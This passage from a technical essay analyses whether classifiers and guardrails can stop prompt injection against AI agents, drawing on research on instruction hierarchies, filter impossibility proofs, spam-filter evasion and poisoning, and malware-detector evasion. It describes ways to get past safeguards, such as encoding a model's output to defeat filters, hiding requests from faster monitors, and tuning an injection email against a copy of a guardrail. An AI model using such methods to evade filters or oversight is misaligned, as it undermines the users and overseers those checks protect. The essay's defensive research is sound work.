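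This argument infers too much from the phrase "predicting the next token", which describes what a model produces but not what it computes on the way. A model could in principle work out who wrote each sentence and use that in its prediction. Chat software already marks whether each piece of text came from the developer, the user or a tool, and training can teach a model to take those markers into account.

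OpenAI researchers tried this on a large scale in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026). They trained GPT-5-Mini to rank instructions by source, with tool results at the bottom. During training, another model kept revising its attacks against the latest version, and short programs graded the responses. The researchers then recruited 127 people to attack the trained model, paid them a bounty for success, and let them refine their attempts. These attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. The latter rate fell to 7.1% when a second copy of the model checked the answers.

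So training does teach a partial separation. But the same trained model scored a perfect 1.00 on OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections against agents, up from 0.44. The two tests used different tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but someone who saw only the perfect score would not have guessed that people could beat the model on about one task in nine.

It is also unclear whether such models learn who is speaking or only what attacks tend to look like. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied four models. They wrapped identical passages in different source markers and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which marker it had seen. They then marked real user messages as tool output. The classifier still gave these messages a 76–88% probability of being user text and never more than 20% of being tool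 output. The models' internal activity therefore depended more on how a message was written, which an attacker controls, than on its marker. The four models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ.

Training a model to resist injections can also have side effects. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared a Llama model with SecAlign, a version that Meta had trained for this purpose. When the user had asked only for a summary, the original model replied to 54.0% of the emails containing a false claim of permission and 49.8% of the neutral emails. SecAlign replied to 88.2% and 85.1%, respectively. The researchers suggest that SecAlign's training may have assumed a simpler situation than the one they tested, where the system's instructions allowed some replies.

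Another approach changes the model's design. Normally a word enters the model as the same list of numbers whether it comes from the user or a stranger. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a model that rotates the numbers for data by 90 degrees, so the same word is represented differently in instructions and in data from the first layer on. Across several model families, this separated instructions from data much more strongly and reduced successful injections without any safety training. The shared representation is therefore a design choice. However, the tests covered only single exchanges, and some injections still succeeded.

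Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn the NCSC's position into a theorem. Suppose someone must guess from a model's internal representation whether a piece of text is trusted, and both answers are equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is:

```
error = (1 − TV) / 2
```

Here TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the two never overlap. At 0.98, the best guess about whether a text is trusted is wrong 1% of the time. Perfect separation requires no overlap, but overlap is certain for words as they first enter an ordinary model, because "send" looks the same in an order and in an email. Pant and colleagues assume there is also overlap in the later layers, where the model has taken context into account, but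 this is the point in dispute. They also exclude designs that enforce separation, such as separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text or an outside program that authorises each tool call.

The NCSC's conclusion holds for current models, but mainly because nothing in them enforces the separation between instructions and data that training encourages. A trained preference has an error rate, which is again an average over some set of inputs. Even perfect separation would not solve the problem of the refund email, because its false statement about the head of department isn't an instruction.

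### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Some researchers have tried to prove that detection must fail. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) gives the oldest of these proofs. It defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself. Suppose a detector *D* could correctly classify any program as a virus or harmless. Someone could then write a program that runs *D* on itself and infects other programs only if *D* classifies it as harmless. *D* would be wrong either way, because the program spreads if classified as harmless and does nothing if classified as a virus, so no such detector can exist.

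This rules out a detector that is right about every program, but not one whose only mistakes are rejecting harmless programs, such as a detector that rejects whatever it can't prove harmless. Evans adds that the theory assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many possible states, so in principle a tool could run any program until it stopped or repeated a state, although this could take an astronomical number of steps.

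Cohen's informal remarks are closer to a guardrail's situation. Although any particular virus can be detected, an attacker can write a virus that evades any particular detector. An attacker who knows a detector's alarm threshold can write a virus that stays below it.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies this kind of reasoning to filters on a model's output. It starts from Rice's theorem, which extends Cohen's conclusion to every non-trivial question about what a program does. A filter therefore can't decide in general whether code a model writes will behave acceptably. Like Cohen's result, this assumes unlimited memory.

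The main proof applies to outputs of limited length. A user asks the model to encode its answer so that a forbidden text looks like a permitted one, then decodes it. For any permitted text, some code exists that turns a forbidden text into it. A filter that sees only the output can't detect whether it has been encoded, so to be consistent it must either allow everything or block everything.

The proof assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes and that an encoded text is as forbidden as the original if the user can decode it. Glukhov and colleagues admit that models made mistakes with complicated codes, but note that a tool for running programs removes this obstacle. The proof also assumes that the filter doesn't know the code, which is more questionable. A filter that reads the whole conversation might notice the user asking for a code, although that request could itself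 contain a program, in which case Rice's theorem would apply again.

A developer can restrict the model to a list of approved outputs, which gives a guarantee but makes the model much less useful. Glukhov and colleagues also recommend standard security measures such as access controls and user monitoring. They point out that even judging every output correctly would not be enough, because a user can request harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful.

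*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers filters that are faster than the model they protect, as most guardrails are. Its proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The standard example is to square a number *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *n*. Whoever made *n* by multiplying two primes can use them to compute the answer quickly, but as far as anyone knows, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

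An attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to such a puzzle as the key. The result looks like random digits, which the attacker uses to make the arbitrary choices of wording in an innocent message. The message therefore has the same statistical pattern as any other. A model with enough time can recover the digits, solve the puzzle and carry out the request, but a much faster filter can't detect the request.

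The theorem shows that this works for at least one model, which is built to look for hidden requests and follow them. Ball and colleagues concede that this model's behaviour is contrived, and nobody has shown that an ordinary commercial model would do the same. The proof also does not cover a filter that can inspect the model's internals, or one with as much computing time as the model, although such a filter would be expensive and would need to be trustworthy.

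Ball and colleagues prove that harm can be hidden in a model's output so that no efficient output filter can recognise it, even one that runs longer than the model. They note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to judge. For example, a filter can easily enforce a rule against sending email to any address outside the company, but judging whether a business plan will quietly exclude certain customers is much harder.

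HTML sanitizers failed where the browser parsed a page differently from the sanitizer. A smaller, faster guardrail may similarly miss the meaning of text that the larger model behind it can interpret.

### Guarantees within a fixed distance

These proofs leave room for a guarantee that covers less than every input. The main positive result for classifiers, certified robustness, is of this kind. It is a proof that small changes to a particular input can't change the verdict. If *v(x)* is the verdict on *x*, a certificate with radius *r* states:

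```
For every x' within distance r of x:  v(x') = v(x).
```

Distance could mean the number of words the attacker replaces. Voting is one way to get a certificate. Suppose a guardrail assigns the words of an email in turn to 15 groups, and a classifier casts one vote for each group. The classifier votes "attack" on 12 groups, a majority, so the guardrail blocks the email. Each replaced word can change only one vote, so an attacker who replaces four words can flip at most four. That leaves at least eight of the 15 votes for "attack", which is still a majority. This holds whichever four words the attacker replaces, even if the attacker knows exactly how the classifier works.

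The certificate covers only the changes it was proved for. If the attacker inserts a word at the beginning, every later word moves to a different group and the proof no longer applies. The classifier also has to judge fragments made of every fifteenth word, which makes it less accurate. Randomised smoothing, a common related method, takes a vote among the classifier's outputs on many randomly altered copies of the input and gives a guarantee that holds with high statistical confidence.

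Some jailbreaks append a string of odd characters to a harmful request to get it past a filter. A method called erase-and-check defends against this by running the filter on the whole text, then again with the last token removed, then the last two, and so on up to a limit of, say, 20. It blocks the text if the filter flags any version. If the attacker added 20 tokens or fewer, one of these versions is the original request, so the method is certain to block the text as long as the filter flags that request on its own.

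The filter must run 21 times instead of once, and each run could block something harmless. If its false positive rate is 1% on each version, the combined rate could reach 21% in the worst case.

Certificates are the closest that classifiers come to a sanitizer's guarantee, because they cover every input within their radius. But a certificate only preserves the verdict on the original text, so it helps only if that verdict is right. The developer uses a test set to measure how often verdicts are right, so the guarantee again depends on average accuracy over *D*. An attacker can also write a new email from scratch, which need not be close to any text that the filter recognises.

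Developers also can't simply make the radius larger. The paired emails about the supplier agreement differ in one clause of about 15 words, but one contains a false claim of permission and the other doesn't. If the certified radius were large enough to cover replacing that clause, the classifier would have to give both emails the same label. A range check's guarantee has no radius because it holds for every input.

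### Ten attacks in a million documents

False alarms also limit what a classifier can guarantee, even when attackers don't adapt. Suppose an agent's guardrail detects 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. If it screens a million documents, ten of which contain attacks, it will on average catch 9.9 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,000 will be real.

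People tend to expect a far higher share, because they think of the 99% and forget how rare attacks are. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this point to systems that watch computer networks for intruders and concluded that the false alarm rate limits their performance. The arithmetic is simplest in odds:

```
odds that an alarm is real = odds of an attack × (detection rate / false positive rate)
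                           = (10 / 999,990) × (99% / 1%)
                           = about 1 to 1,010
```

Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change the result. Only lowering the false positive rate would help much. The table shows the effect of lowering it, under the optimistic assumption that the guardrail keeps its 99% detection rate.

| False positive rate | False alarms per million documents | Share of alarms that are real |
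|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 50% |

For even half of its alarms to be real, the guardrail can wrongly flag at most about one harmless document in 100,000. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) notes that injection detectors need an extremely low false positive rate to be effective, and that many existing ones don't perform well enough.

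A developer can move down the table by raising the threshold, but this also lowers the detection rate. If the guardrail caught only six of the ten attacks at the strictest setting, its operators would see a manageable 16 alarms, but four attacks would reach the agent.

The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person reviews each one for a minute, 10,000 alarms take 167 hours. If the guardrail withholds the document instead, nobody reviews anything, but the agent loses one in every 100 harmless documents. An agent that reads 100 harmless documents for one task would then have about a 63% chance of losing at least one, assuming that the errors are independent. Asking the user to confirm an action is less disruptive, at least until the user starts approving everything. False alarms also make up a smaller share of all alarms where attacks are common. If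 one document in 100 were an attack, about half of the original guardrail's alarms would be correct.

All of these figures assume a fixed detection rate, but an adaptive attacker can change it. If attackers learn to evade the guardrail half the time, it catches five attacks instead of ten, and the total number of alarms falls from about 10,010 to 10,005, a drop that someone watching the total would not notice.

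## What did two decades of spam filtering show?

Email spam is one of the best-documented cases of attackers adapting to a text classifier. Early filters worked well until spammers began breaking up suspicious words with punctuation and adding innocent ones, and each improvement in the filters led to new tricks. From 2004 onwards, researchers found that these filters were fairly easy to evade. Yet Gmail's users see only a small fraction of the spam sent to them, and much of the reason lies outside the text classifier.

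### Filtering as a game

Most machine learning assumes that the data doesn't depend on the classifier. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) dropped this assumption and treated spam filtering as a game. The filter's owner gains from correct decisions and loses from errors. The spammer gains when a message gets through but loses something with every change made to it, since a heavily edited advertisement may no longer sell anything. The spammer therefore makes the changes that get the message past the filter with the smallest loss, or gives up if that loss would exceed the gain from delivery.

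Dalvi and colleagues experimented with naive Bayes, the standard spam filter at the time. It gives each word a weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knew every weight. The spammer gained 20 units for a delivered message and lost one for each added word, and so could add up to 20 words without a net loss.

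The test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of the original spam messages, and all 481 after the spammer added words. It wrongly blocked two legitimate messages in both cases, so its false positive rate did not reflect the attack. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408 spam messages.

An improved version of the filter accounts for the spammer's changes. For each incoming message, it works out which spam messages the spammer would have turned into that message and takes their probability into account. It missed 93 spam messages with added words and 164 with synonyms, and it never blocked more than one legitimate message. Against added words, it did as well as the original filter did with no attacker.

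However, this worked because the filter predicted the spammer's strategy exactly, while the spammer assumed the old filter was still in place. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, their strategies never stabilized. Words that disguised spam in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer stopped using them, and then they were no longer signs of spam.

### How many test messages does an attacker need?

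Real spammers don't know a filter's weights, but they can open an account with the email provider, send themselves test messages and see which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many such tests a spammer would need. They assumed that the spammer has an ideal message, and that the cost *a(x)* of sending some other message *x* depends on how much it differs from the ideal one. The spammer wants to get close to this minimum:

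```
cheapest evasion = the smallest a(x) among all messages x that the filter accepts
```

For linear filters, which add up weights as naive Bayes does, Lowd and Meek proved that the number of tests a spammer needs grows only polynomially with the number of features the filter examines. If the features are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a word appears, and every change counts equally, the spammer can always find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The spammer can do this without reconstructing the filter or working out whether a particular word can ever affect the verdict, which is an NP-complete problem with no known efficient solution.

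Some filters are harder to search. Lowd and Meek describe one that accepts only two exact messages. A spammer who knows one of them can find the other only by a lucky guess or by trying an exponential number of possibilities. Such a filter is useless for email, because an email filter has to accept messages that nobody has written yet.

Lowd and Meek tested their method on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labeled as spam or legitimate. One filter used naive Bayes. The other used maximum entropy, which also adds up weights but chooses them to separate the two classes as well as possible. The simulated spammer knew only a list of ordinary English words, a small part of the filters' 290,000 features. With a list of 1,000 common words, the median attack on naive Bayes changed 34 words after about 25,000 tests. Against maximum entropy, it changed 12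 words after about 10,000 tests. These medians exclude the runs in which the search never got started, which were 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek expected that a spammer could usually fix this by starting from a different pair of messages.

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to a much larger family of classifiers. Each message is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and the classifier divides the space into a blocked region and an allowed region. The results apply if either region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. This covers linear filters and many anomaly detectors, which allow whatever is close enough to normal.

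Suppose that the blocked region is convex and that the attacker wants to evade the filter with the smallest total change, summed across features. If any evasion is possible within a given limit on total change, then changing a single feature by the full limit will also work for at least one feature. The attacker therefore needs to test only two points per feature, one in each direction, to learn whether the limit is high enough, and can then raise or lower it and repeat. With 100 features, and a starting estimate of the minimum change that could be wrong by a factor of 1,000, the attacker needs at most 800 tests to find an evasion within twice the minimum.

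The result depends heavily on how the attacker measures the size of a change. If the measure is straight-line distance, Nelson and colleagues prove that any method needs exponentially many tests in the worst case. Their formula gives about 1.3 million tests for the same 100 features and the same accuracy. This barrier doesn't help much with spam, because the natural way to measure edits to an email is to add up the changes.

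These proofs also assume that the filter stays fixed during testing, and that the attacker knows which features it uses and can test any point in the space. A real spammer has to write an email that corresponds to each point, which Nelson and colleagues say is generally difficult. The tests may also reveal the attacker, because they are all variations on the message the attacker wants to send. A neural network that processes whole sentences need not have a convex region of either kind, so the proofs don't establish how many attempts it takes to evade a modern guardrail.

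### Adding innocent words

For most spammers, a reusable list of words that makes any message look more legitimate is more useful than the best disguise for one message. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how many such words would get half of the currently blocked spam past the same two types of filter. The table shows the number of test messages in parentheses.

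| How the spammer finds the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing public collections of text, without testing the filter | 112 words (0) | 149 words (0) |
| Testing words and keeping the first ones that help | 59 words (3,083) | 20 words (4,262) |
| Testing words and keeping the most effective ones | 29 words (61,982) | 9 words (68,987) |

Even a spammer who never tested the filter could get a message past it by adding 150 words or fewer. But adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers were already doing it and the filters had learned to detect it.

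On ordinary test messages, with both filters set to block 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But a spammer who could test the filter needed only nine words to defeat it, compared with 29 for naive Bayes, because it relied more heavily on a few strongly weighted words. An operator who chose between the two using a static test set would have picked the one that was easier for such a spammer to evade.

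Lowd and Meek considered several defences. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but spammers could work the words into plausible sentences. It could also give inconsistent answers to confuse anyone testing it, but spammers could repeat their tests and average the results, and legitimate users would suffer the extra errors.

The only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. The attacks initially reduced the amount of spam the filters caught by 63% to 99.9%. After the researchers retrained the filters on examples of the disguised spam, the filters caught almost exactly as much as before the attacks, and often slightly more. But the spammer in this experiment kept using the same word lists, so the result shows only that a filter can recover from an attack once its operator has examples of it. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster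 than spammers can find new words.

### When the attacker supplies the training data

Retraining has its own weakness because spammers write part of the training data. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* how an attacker could use this against SpamBayes, a popular free filter. The attacker sends messages full of words that are common in legitimate mail. The filter's owner correctly labels these messages as spam, and after the next retraining the filter treats those words as suspicious. It then starts keeping legitimate mail out of the inbox, until the owner gives up and turns the filter off.

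In a training set of 10,000 messages, about 100 attack messages, or 1%, were enough to make the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the messages were enormous. At 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail combined.

In a narrower version of the attack, the attacker tries to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. An attacker who could guess 30% of the message's words changed how the filter classified it in 60% of cases.

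Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that measures how training on each new message would affect the filter's accuracy and excludes any message that does clear damage. In a small trial, it caught every message from the broad attack and flagged no ordinary spam. It failed against the narrow attack because the damage was to a message that had not arrived yet, so the measurements missed it. A second defence, which adjusted the filter's thresholds after each retraining, stopped the filter from labelling legitimate mail as spam. But it also made the filter "unsure" about almost all real spam, which left it of little use. They left the narrow attack as an open problem.

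### What email providers added

By 2007, researchers had shown how to get around statistical filters by editing messages, and in 2008 they showed how to corrupt the filters themselves. Over the same period, Google was describing its fight against spam as a success. In *The War Against Spam*, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explain that the company's filtering combined hand-written rules, rules found by machine learning, grouping of similar messages, and a good deal of information about senders.

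Part of this information came from sender authentication. The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can check. Like the range check on a table, these are yes-or-no checks with an exact meaning, and rewording a message does not help it pass. But they only establish which domain takes responsibility for the message, and a spammer can register a domain and authenticate it correctly.

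Authentication is useful mainly because it makes it possible to track senders' reputations. Google counted how much spam and legitimate mail came from each domain and network address, using its own classifiers and users' "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" clicks. It immediately labeled mail from sources with very bad reputations as spam. Reputations could change quickly, which mattered because the content and origin of a phishing campaign could change by the hour. A spammer who found wording that got past the content filter would still need a sender that Google trusted, and sending spam from it would damage its reputation.

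Spammers adapted to this as well by creating thousands of accounts on reputable free email services and sending spam from there. They got people to solve the puzzles meant to block automated sign-ups. Google responded by testing outgoing mail too. To make its filter harder to study, it also decided not to sort the spam folder by how suspicious each message looked. Sorting would have helped users find mistakes, but it would also have helped spammers, who regularly tested whether their messages got through.

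User reports have gaps. Taylor and colleagues point out that if fewer than half of recipients report a new kind of spam, a careless training process could label most copies of it as legitimate. They also note that people who never look in their spam folders never report the mistakes there. This weakens their own evidence that Google seldom blocks legitimate mail, which is that users rarely feel a need to check the folder.

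### Gmail's rules and figures today

Google has since turned much of this into formal rules. According to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, anyone who sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours permanently becomes a "bulk sender". Bulk senders must use both SPF and DKIM and include one-click unsubscribe in marketing messages. Google tells them to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3% (15 complaints per 5,000 messages). Above 0.1%, fewer of a sender's messages reach the inbox. In November 2025, Google began enforcing the requirements more strictly, including by slowing down or permanently rejecting mail that doesn't meet them.

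These rules make it harder to send large amounts of unwanted mail from any one place, and none of them requires Google to judge from a message's wording whether it is spam.

The rules have changed how people send email. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reported in 2023 that unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users fell by 75% after the company began to require some form of authentication. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites a later Google figure of 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, though Valimail sells authentication services. Both figures count unauthenticated mail, some of which was legitimate, so they don't show how much spam the rules stopped.

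Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam emails every minute. If both numbers are right, up to about 10,000 spam messages a minute still get through, or some 14 million a day. That is a minor nuisance when spread over Gmail's billions of inboxes, but it means that spammers get past the filter millions of times a day. The true number could be higher, because Google can only count the misses it discovers.

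Attackers are still adapting. Google says in a security document for business customers that 63% of the malicious documents it blocks differ from one day to the next. The company has responded with language models. In December 2024, Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* described one trained on spam, phishing and malware that blocked 20% more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times as many user reports each day. Users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of that holiday season than a year earlier, although Google had introduced several changes at once.

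None of these figures separates spam written by language models from the rest. In 2005, Lowd and Meek suggested that a spammer could use a language model to turn a list of innocent words into sentences. Today's models can do this well and can write a different version for every recipient, which makes it harder to recognise a campaign by its repeated text. But fluent writing doesn't give a new domain a good reputation, raise a sending limit or stop recipients from clicking "Report Spam". Language models should therefore do more damage to filters that rely on wording than to Gmail's defences as a whole.

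### Why this is less reassuring for agents

A spam filter can be easy to evade and still succeed, because a single miss matters little. Dalvi and colleagues call a miss "a relatively insignificant event", and their experiments penalized blocking a legitimate message 10 to 1,000 times as heavily as letting spam through. Spammers need volume because few recipients buy anything. Lowd and Meek consider it reasonable for a spammer to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million emails past a filter, but think even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. An operator can remove most of a campaign's value by blocking most of its messages or shutting it down after an hour.

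Suppose that a filter misses 0.1% of hostile messages and an attacker sends 3,000 of them, each with an independent chance of passing. On average, three get through. This does little harm if the messages are advertisements, because the recipients can delete them. But an attacker trying to get a user's bank statements from an agent may need it to obey only one message, and if all 3,000 are aimed at that agent, there is about a 95% chance that at least one reaches it.

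Sending 3,000 emails to one mailbox would be conspicuous, and a volume limit would probably stop it. But an attacker with access to a copy of the guardrail can experiment on that copy instead, as spammers do on their own accounts. The attacker can then send a single email from a properly authenticated domain, which doesn't exceed any limit and may have no earlier complaints against it.

User reports would help less as well. People report spam they see, but an agent may read a malicious email and act on it without the user seeing the message. Without reports, the operator has fewer examples for retraining and less reason to lower the sender's reputation. Web pages and shared files, which agents also read, often have no authenticated sender.

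Spam filters also have an easier statistical problem than guardrails do. Lowd and Meek noted in 2005 that most email was already spam. If half of all messages are spam, a filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate messages is right about 99% of the messages it blocks. When attacks are rare, a guardrail with the same error rates can be right about only one in 1,000.

Phishing is a closer comparison than advertising, since one successful message can empty someone's account. Taylor and colleagues recognised in 2007 that the two kinds of spam needed different treatment, and suggested penalising missed phishing messages more heavily and giving users more warning about them. A heavier penalty for misses in an agent's guardrail would mean a stricter threshold and more blocked documents.

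The methods that limit spam should still work against prompt injections that resemble spam, such as one malicious email sent to a million mailboxes in the hope that some have agents. The attacker needs many deliveries from a limited number of senders, which gives the email provider many chances to notice the attack. These methods offer much less protection to a company whose agent is worth attacking individually.

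## What did attacks on malware detectors show?

An attack on a single agent resembles malware more than spam, because one malicious file that gets through can be enough to take over a computer. Malware detection also looks easier for a classifier than spam detection, because disguising a malicious file may break the part that does the damage, while a spammer can reword an advertisement freely. Researchers can check whether the changed file still works by opening it on an isolated computer, and careful studies count an evasion only if it does.

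### Two attacks on PDF detectors

A malicious PDF typically uses a bug in the victim's PDF reader to run the attacker's code. PDFrate, an online service built by academic researchers, classified PDFs using 202 features, such as file size and number of fonts. It used a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and a file's score was the share of trees that labeled it malicious.

Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, attacked the live PDFrate service with 100 malicious files from its own training data. All but three originally received a maliciousness score of 100%. The researchers could read 135 of PDFrate's features and change 68 of them. They built a substitute detector, adjusted each file against it, and uploaded only the finished version, without probing the service for weaknesses. A separate analysis service confirmed that the changed files were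 still malicious.

Attackers who knew only the features PDFrate used reduced its median score for malicious files to about 33% with the better of two methods. When they also knew its algorithm and training data, they reduced the score only slightly further, to 28%. The substitute classifier they used in the first case classified just 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly, but it was accurate enough for designing the attack.

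PDFrate was an easy target in some ways, because its training data was public and its operators did not retrain it regularly. The attack also exploited a difference between how PDFrate and PDF readers interpret a file, much like the mismatches that defeat HTML sanitizers. The researchers admit that anyone who knew what to look for could trivially detect their changes.

Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, used a program that made random changes to a malicious PDF, tested the results, kept the most promising versions and changed them again. Each version went to a detector, which returned a score, and to a virtual machine, which showed whether the file still contacted the same internet addresses as the original. The program could test an unlimited number of versions.

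Xu and colleagues attacked local copies of PDFrate and of Hidost, a detector designed to resist evasion. Hidost's developers had reported that the "strongest conceivable mimicry attack" increased its misses only from 28 to 30 in 5,000 files. Xu and colleagues' program found working, undetected versions of all 500 test files for both detectors. On one desktop computer, this took an average of 16 minutes per file against PDFrate and five against Hidost.

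The 500 files came from a collection of almost 11,000. Most of the others dropped out because they showed no network activity in the virtual machines, which has little to do with how easy they were to disguise. The selection also excluded files that Hidost missed before the program began disguising them. There were 882 of these among the 1,384 working files that the researchers had rewritten in a standard form.

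Xu and colleagues blame the features the detectors relied on. PDFrate, for example, had learned to treat a file without fonts as suspicious, because malware authors rarely bother to include text. That pattern held in the training data, but fonts don't determine whether a file is dangerous, and an attacker can change the number of fonts without affecting the malicious code.

*Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) reports a 100% evasion rate against the same two detectors without using their scores, so hiding the scores doesn't prevent evasion. An attacker may not even need access to the target detector. For 388 of the 500 files, versions that the program had developed against Hidost also evaded PDFrate. Versions developed against PDFrate evaded Hidost for only two files, so success against one detector doesn't guarantee success against another.

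Commercial products can have similar weaknesses. In 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber reported a general way to get known malware past Cylance's antivirus software, which relied on machine learning.

### A disguised file must still work

A classifier treats a file as a list of features. An attacker who knows the classifier can often calculate which changes to the list would make the file look harmless, but a real file with those features may not exist. In one of Šrndić and Laskov's examples, the calculation gave a file size of minus 426,760 bytes. Changing one feature can also change others. For example, adding an author's name makes the file larger and can shift the relative positions of other items.

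Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, define the attacker's task in terms of real objects. Given a malicious object *z*, the attacker looks for a sequence of changes *T* that satisfies:

```
classify(features(T(z))) = harmless
```

*T* must also meet four conditions. It can use only the changes available to the attacker, who may be able to add code but not remove it. The changed object has to keep its original function and look genuine to a person who inspects it. The changes also have to survive any preprocessing, such as a tool that strips out unused code before the classifier runs.

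These conditions stop many attacks that seem to succeed when only a file's list of features is altered. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) ran an attack on such lists that defeated their detectors more than 99% of the time. When they turned the altered lists into real PDFs, the attack failed about 94% of the time, largely because the changes had broken the files.

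A careful attacker can still meet all four conditions. Pierazzi and colleagues disguised malicious Android apps by adding code from harmless ones. They tested the attack on Drebin, a well-known detector that examines apps without running them, and on a hardened version that spreads its decisions over more features, so an attacker has to change more of them. Both detectors missed every app that the attack software could process without crashing, and disguising an app took a few minutes on average. The attack used full knowledge of the detectors, which is a demanding but standard test because a defence shouldn't depend on secrecy.

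Text is much easier to change than malware. Pierazzi and colleagues compare attacks from several fields, including Xu and colleagues' attack on PDF malware detectors and an earlier attack on text classifiers.

| Condition | Malicious PDF | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Available changes | Adding or removing parts of the document's structure | Changing characters or words |
| Original function | The file still shows its malicious network activity | The sentence keeps its meaning |
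| Looks genuine | A PDF reader can open it | The edits are small and people find the result plausible |
| Survives preprocessing | No, if the detector's owner removes misleading features | Not explicitly considered |

An attacker writing a prompt injection has even more freedom than the last column suggests. If nobody reads an email before the agent does, the email doesn't have to look plausible to a person. The attacker can also change the meaning of any sentence, as long as the agent still does what the attacker wants. A small error can break exploit code, but a language model can usually interpret a misspelled or unusually worded request.

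An injection still has to work on the model, and a disguise that gets it past the guardrail may also confuse the agent. But an attacker can check for this by testing the email on a similar model, as Xu and colleagues tested their PDFs in a virtual machine. The need to keep an attack working therefore helps guardrails less than it helps malware detectors, and the malware detectors in these studies failed despite it.

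### Why detectors do worse in the field

Laboratory results can overstate a detector's accuracy even if nobody attacks it. Many researchers shuffle their samples, train on most of them and test on the rest. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so the training set probably contains a relative of almost every test program. Some of those relatives may have appeared after the test program, and a detector in use couldn't have trained on them.

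*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. An extended version (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) repeated the work with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. In both studies, about 10% of the apps were malicious, close to the estimated share among real Android apps. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

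| Study | Detector | Past and future mixed | Trained on 2014, tested on later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendlebury and colleagues | Drebin | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Pendlebury and colleagues | MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Kan and colleagues | Drebin | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Kan and colleagues | DeepDrebin | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The share of malware in the test set also affects a detector's score. Pendlebury and colleagues trained MaMaDroid on apps from 2014, 90% of them malicious, and tested it on later ones. Changing only the share of malicious apps in the test set, from 10% to 90%, raised its score from 0.30 to 0.96.

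Attackers cause only part of the decline over time, because Android and harmless apps change too. Kan and colleagues found the effect less pronounced for Windows programs and PDFs.

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of more than 3.2 million files, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs, collected over 64 weeks. A simple classifier trained on the first 52 weeks and tested on the last 12 caught 94.48% of the malware at a 1% false positive rate. This suggests that a classifier's performance drops little in the first few weeks after training.

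The dataset also has a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products all missed at first. On the ordinary test files, the classifier scored a random malicious file higher than a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. On the challenge files, this fell to 95.4%, so the classifier ranked a pair wrongly about 15 times as often. For PDFs alone, the figure fell from 98.8% to 78.0%.

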